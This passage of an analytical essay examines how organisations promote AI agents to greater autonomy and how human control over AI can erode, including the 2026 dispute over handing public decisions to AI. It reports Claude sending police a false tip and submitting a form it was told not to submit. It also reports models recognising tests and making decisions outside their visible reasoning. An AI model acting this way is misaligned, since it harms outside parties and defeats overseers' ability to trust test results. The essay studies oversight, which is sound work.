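The figures also fit a simpler explanation. Somebody who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so has little need to interrupt. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way left to object. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when approval is automatic, and that this never changes with experience. Suppose also that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. New users, with 20% automatic sessions, would interrupt

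0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

of turns, and experienced users, with 40%, would interrupt

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

The switch to automatic approval could therefore explain the whole increase without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. The two interruption rates are invented to fit the increase, and the real ones may be closer together. Anthropic could settle this by publishing separate interruption rates for sessions with and without automatic approval.

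Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed what they wanted. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they stepped in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

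The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. They reached that number in at most five months, or about five sessions a day, and people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then. Those who remained may have been more willing than average to approve automatically from the start.

A drop in manual approvals may matter less than it seems, because they are often a weak check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users who turn off requests they no longer read lose little protection, but if they then turn to other work, even the nominal live supervision is gone.

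Some evidence suggests that knowing the task helps people direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. Novices achieved a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success.

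These comparisons adjust for the kind and value of the work, but the expertise rating partly depends on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. The study also didn't count the errors users missed. Still, the results suggest that a promotion rule should consider how well the supervisor knows the task, not only how long they have used the agent. Someone who has spent 750 sessions building websites may be a novice at checking a payroll system.

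In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% (about 8,000), such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. An organisation could require approval for irreversible actions and review the rest later, which would reduce approval fatigue.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' systems, including websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes the case that drew the most attention, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test on 18 July. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit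 submitting forms. The site flagged the tip as spam.

In a separate case, the same model submitted a form despite being instructed to stop before that step, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Better instructions might have prevented the police tip, but not the form submission. Blocking the test software from submitting forms on live websites would have prevented both.

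Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases minimal. It expanded its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, and it moved some tests offline. In staged delegation, this counts as a demotion, and it applied to all the evaluations, not only those with known incidents. The company also built tools to detect and block such actions. The tools stopped every reported case, but this was a weak test because the engineers already knew which cases the tools had to stop.

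The demotion came late because Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late September, more than two months after the police tip. The police called the delay in detection and reporting unacceptable. HAIF's rule of immediate demotion after a critical error would not have helped, because it takes effect only once somebody notices the error. The correction rate for the assigned task might not have changed, because an agent can do what its user wanted while also acting on another organisation's system without the user seeing it. Promotion rules should therefore require a record of everything the agent did, and require somebody to check that record for actions outside the task.

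### When the model changes

An agent's track record applies to a particular version of the model. As with updates to Doctronic's software, a new version may be worse at one skill, and it may make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to look for. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires new approval after a substantial change to the algorithms, but most of the other promotion rules described so far don't.

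Weber and Taneja's software tests an update against its quality scores and rejects the update if the scores fall. If quality drops in use, the software tries to determine whether the agent has got worse or whether the professional's methods or the scoring have changed. If the agent has got worse, the remedy is to restore the earlier version and review more often. Bara likewise treats a drift in the model's behaviour as a reason to reassess its tier. But neither approach requires an agent to earn its promotion again after every update.

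Azevedo's model reduces the weight of old evidence gradually. If new observations arrive at rate η and old ones lose relevance at rate δ, the agent's estimated success rate settles at

(η*s* + δ*s*₀)/(η + δ)

where *s* is its true success rate and *s*₀ is the rate assumed without any evidence. With η = 10, δ = 2, a true rate of 80% and a cautious starting assumption of zero, the agent gets credit for only 67%. That suits slow changes in the work. A new model can change everything overnight, so an organisation would have to discount the old record all at once.

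Restarting the cycle count after each model update would be the safest rule, but it could keep agents from reaching the higher tiers. HAIF requires at least 16 cycles to reach Tier 4, which takes 32 weeks with two-week cycles. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, an agent that started again each time would reach Tier 2 after six weeks but never reach Tier 3.

A company can requalify an agent with less work by running the new version on stored cases with known answers. If the company has 1,000 such cases and the new version gives a different result in 40, staff can concentrate on those 40. The company can then return the agent to prior review for a shorter period than before and keep the old version available in case the new one fails. This works well for matching invoices but less well for an agent that browses websites or deals with customers, because each action changes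 what happens next and stored cases cannot reproduce that. The stored cases also come from the past, so they won't contain the new invoice layout that caused the trouble in window 7.

### When the model recognises a test

A record of good behaviour in tests may not carry over to use if the model can tell the two apart. The effect on the evidence is similar to that of reviewers who miss errors. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then *n* tests without a problem support an upper bound of only

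3/((1 − *r*)*n*)

If the model recognises 80% of the tests, 300 clean results support an upper bound of 5%, rather than 1%, on the rate of bad behaviour. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about how it will behave in use. Developers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 made some decisions outside its visible reasoning, according to Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage, aided chemical weapons research* (2026). A model may therefore recognise a test without its written reasoning showing it, so nobody knows the share of tests recognised, *r*, with much confidence.

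Mistaking a real system for a simulation is also dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes incidents in which Anthropic's models acted against real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error left the tests connected to the open internet. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real can still do harm if it is wrongly told they are not.

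One remedy is to collect the evidence from ordinary work, by placing test cases in the real queue or reviewing a random sample of finished tasks without warning. Real work is harder to mistake for a test, and Anthropic could not always tell whether the actions in its data were real or simulated. But a model may still behave differently after promotion, when it no longer has to request approval. An organisation can partly test for this by removing approval requests for a small random share of low-risk tasks and checking all of them afterwards. It cannot safely do this for irreversible actions, where it most needs the evidence.

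For those actions, limits on access are more dependable than a behavioural record. If the payment system enforces a £500 limit, an agent cannot pay more than that, whatever it has recognised. Engineers should test the limit before relying on it, since the models in the security tests were supposed to have no internet access.

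## The 2026 dispute over handing public decisions to advanced AI

Promotion rules for AI agents cover one skill or task at a time. In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about the larger question of whether people should ever hand decisions about their society to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person.

### What Axios reported and what the AI leaders said

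In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills did not attribute this view to the company. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

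Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei favoured turning decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. But he also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

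Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he thought the same argument ruled out government by AI.

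He distinguished this from AI completing a specific task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called his view on such tasks mixed. He thought more automation would save many lives, but he saw a case for limiting AI that builds its own successors and for slowing some uses to give workers time to adapt. He wanted governments, companies and individual consumers to make these choices, rather than a single decision-maker.

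Amodei defended his earlier remark about weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had refused to allow its existing models in autonomous weapons. He did not explain his remark about life-critical cases, though that remark fits his post if he meant tasks such as driving. AFP was therefore only partly right when it noted, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, that he did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

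Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both commented before the Axios article appeared, without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Wang wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* that Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

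Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month. He said that to prevent one, companies would have to account for competitive pressure and for both accidental and intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Earlier in 2026, he and OpenAI's chief researcher wrote in a blog post that people should keep the job of deciding what is worth doing. The post also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals, The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported.

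All three men say they reject government by AI. Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Amodei's denial matched his public record, but that neither Amodei nor his rivals had worked out an alternative to letting AI take charge.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but it is hard to apply in a public office. Raising a welfare debt is a specific task that software can complete from start to finish, as it did under Robodebt, but it also exercises the state's power over a person. Writing the income rule is plainly governing. Deciding whether a missing payslip counts against somebody falls in between, because it means choosing how much proof is fair to demand. An agency that automates thousands of these small judgements could change its policy without a minister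 or parliament choosing to.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." He wants G20 leaders to sign a Manchester Compact at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. The table lists the four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

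| Guardrail | What it would require | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Which decisions need a person, how fast that person must act, and what share of errors they must catch |
| Openness | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, and the deadline |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses the experts, and whether a bad finding stops a release |
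| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Who weighs a benefit against a loss of control |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these could fill some of the gaps. Burnham was acting on a letter from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute warned there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also said it was highly uncertain whether AI would outpace human control.

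The principle's effect depends on what "control" means. Requiring a person to approve each action would ban every driverless car in California, while requiring only that someone be able to switch the system off would have allowed a Patriot battery in automatic mode in 2003. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Burnham said he wants human control "at every level" of AI development, but an agency that buys a finished system also needs to know what kind of control it must keep. Two of the four guardrails, on openness and independent checks, apply only to developers, so they would not have addressed Robodebt, where the fault lay with the departments that adopted the rule.

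India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a similar compact at the G20 in November 2025. He wanted ultimate responsibility for decisions to remain with humans, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. A government could satisfy that by naming an official to take the blame for decisions the official never sees. Burnham's wording is stronger because it also includes the ability to intervene.

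Winning agreement will be difficult. In September President Trump dismissed international guardrails and wrote that AI needed only a strong and smart president, although he spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting President Xi in November.

### Three positions on what to delegate

Some people think certain decisions should never be handed to AI, however good it becomes. Amodei's comparison with autocracy is a strong argument for this, because it does not depend on AI making mistakes. Even a program that perfectly predicted which government would serve voters best could not fully replace an election, because part of an election's value is that voters make the choice.

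Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that automated forces, automated offices and revenue from data centres could remove that need. On this view, decisions about using force should stay with people partly because people can refuse an order. Ball was giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agreed with his goal but objected that he had described what to prevent much more clearly than what to build.

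Most of the gates described so far widen AI's authority as evidence accumulates. This approach treats tasks differently according to their risks, lets officials correct mistakes through demotion, and gives opponents something they can check. But it works best where people agree on what an error is. A false debt is an error, whereas two competent ministers could divide the same budget differently between schools and hospitals. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. A good record on easily checked tasks is weak evidence about performance on open-ended ones, which include much of politics.

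The argument against waiting to hand decisions to AI is that people are harmed in the meantime. According to Mills, Amodei and others reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is driverless cars. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a city's refusal kept 100 million miles a year in human hands, it would cause about 310 more injury crashes annually. Kapoor and colleagues, who do not want AI to run society, also cite resistance to driverless cars as an example of the harm done by preserving the status quo.

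This argument is convincing for driving, where people want much the same result and can count the crashes. It does not follow that AI should decide how much of a city to give to cars. Altman rejects the trade itself, and said in November that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch". A person can consistently accept all three arguments by applying them to different decisions. They would then need a way to tell which argument applies to which decision, and a reason to think that many separate handovers will not add up to the one that everybody rejects.

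### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they could add up to that even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys anyone. The argument has six premises.

1. The economy, culture and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They vote, boycott and choose what to buy, and the systems also depend on their work. A government that needs educated taxpayers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs police officers has to avoid orders that they would refuse to carry out.
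3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Striking workers have no leverage over an employer that doesn't need them.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising to protect it. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over them just as it stops depending on their taxes.
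6. If all the systems drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe, because people might eventually be unable to meet even basic needs.

Their evidence for the second and third premises includes rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This evidence is relevant but limited, since such states still employ people as soldiers and clerks. The last step is the most speculative, because people who have lost their economic leverage may still have votes, courts and property. The paper does not estimate how much influence they would keep or how likely it is that they could never recover the rest.

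Ball has a similar worry that doesn't depend on any particular AI failure. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which again gives only his own views, he warns that wise decisions at every step could still produce a bad overall result. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them, and competitors have the same incentive to remove theirs.

### Five agencies that all pass

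An invented example shows how this could happen inside one government. Five agencies handle benefits, tax, building permits, business licences and student loans. Each employs 1,000 caseworkers and would need 600 to run a basic service by hand. Each introduces an AI system that makes fewer errors than its staff did, and keeps 300 experienced caseworkers to oversee it. The gate requires a plan for withdrawing the system, and each agency plans to use its own 300 caseworkers and borrow 300 from the others.

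Each plan is sound on its own, since even the last agency to delegate could borrow 300 of the 1,200 experienced caseworkers left in the other four. But all five agencies are relying on the same caseworkers. Once all five have delegated, the government has 1,500 experienced caseworkers, enough to take back two functions at once but not three.

Suppose also that a tenth of these caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements have never decided a case by hand. After *t* years, 1,500 × 0.9^*t* caseworkers can still decide cases by hand.

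| Years after all five have delegated | Experienced caseworkers | Functions the government could take back at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,094 | 1 |
| 9 | 581 | 0 |

By the ninth year the government can no longer take back even one function, although every agency passed its gate and no system has failed. The example understates the problem because it assumes that a tax officer can decide on student loans and that nobody's skills fade.

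The risk also depends on whether the systems fail together. If each of the five systems has an independent 5% chance of having to be withdrawn in a given year, the chance of losing three or more in the same year is about 0.1%. If all five run on the same model and a fault in that model forces the withdrawals, the chance is 5%. An agency looking only at its own system would see the same 5% in both cases.

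The example supports one part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that locally reasonable decisions can remove a collective ability that nobody chose to give up. It does not show that the loss is permanent. Voters could elect a government that hires and trains thousands of caseworkers, at great expense and over several years. That would be harder if people had stopped training for work they expected machines to take over, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, because the government would also lack people to train new caseworkers.

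Public agencies can also limit their use of AI more easily than private companies can. A company that keeps costly human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. The tax office has no competitor, so a single government can impose a limit on all its agencies, although it may still fear falling behind other countries.

### How fast institutions change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They were not writing about *Gradual Disempowerment*, but if they are right, governments will have time to notice staff disappearing and change course. In the earlier paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that control would stay mainly with people and organisations, and that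 controlling AI would make up a growing share of people's jobs. In that case, the state would still depend on human workers, who could refuse to cooperate.

The history of Robodebt weakens this reassurance. The department expanded the scheme quickly and was slow to admit its mistake, because the government had budgeted for the savings. Institutions may delay automation that needs new laws, training and equipment while rushing through any that they expect to cut staff. People whose job is to control AI can also lose the skills they need to do it, as Bainbridge warned.

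Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that government can be fully automated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they argue that even AI with general human-level intelligence would not necessarily lead to a truly post-human bureaucracy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A society whose institutions were breaking down might well struggle to keep building better AI. These objections apply to the most extreme outcome. Much less advanced technology could replace the staff of the five agencies, and the calculation behind Robodebt was simple division.

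### Extra conditions for many delegations

If separate gates can all work and still leave a government unable to recover, some conditions have to apply to all the handovers together. One is a practical test of reversibility. Each agency could switch its system off for one week a year, about 2% of the time, and have staff decide real cases, which would also help them keep some of their skills. Several agencies would have to do this in the same week, because otherwise they could all pass by borrowing the same 300 people.

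Another is a limit on how much the government delegates at once. For every group of agencies whose systems could fail together, the government should have enough staff to run all of those agencies by hand. In the example, five agencies that use one model need 3,000 people and have 1,500. The government could keep more staff, or use three unrelated models so that no more than two agencies share one. The second solution would work at first because two agencies need only 1,200 people, but it would fail after three years unless new staff also learned to decide cases by hand. It would also fail if the three suppliers' models shared a weakness.

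Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking broader measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. They support legal limits on AI's autonomy but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that accept limits may lose ground to those that don't. These pressures are a reason to set limits before agencies have spent the savings.

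Democratic consent would also have to cover all the delegated decisions together. Under Ben Green's proposal, the public would approve each algorithm, but citizens could reasonably approve all five systems one by one and reject the combination. Parliament could vote on a register of everything the government has delegated, with each authorisation expiring unless members renew it. The period has to be short, because in the example parliament would no longer have a choice by the time of a ten-year review. Consent also requires accurate information, which the Australian cabinet did not get about income averaging. More voting is not a complete remedy, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that direct democracy could leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on culture.

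Finally, based on the arguments above, people would permanently keep two kinds of decisions. The first kind is decisions whose legitimacy depends on who makes them, which covers elections, lawmaking and going to war. The second is decisions that control whether people can undo other delegations, such as closing the last manual office or restoring a suspended system. Medical renewals, refunds and driving fit neither category, so evidence could justify delegating them.

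A rule that reserves a decision for humans is easy to evade, because a minister can sign whatever the AI recommends. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. As a safeguard, officials could record their own decision and reasons on a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. If they can't do that, the AI is already making the decision. Reserving decisions for humans will sometimes produce worse results, and reserving too many would bring back the problems of refusing to delegate. Amodei says he would accept less efficient government for the sake of self-determination. Voters who had seen how the delay harmed them might disagree about how much efficiency to give up.
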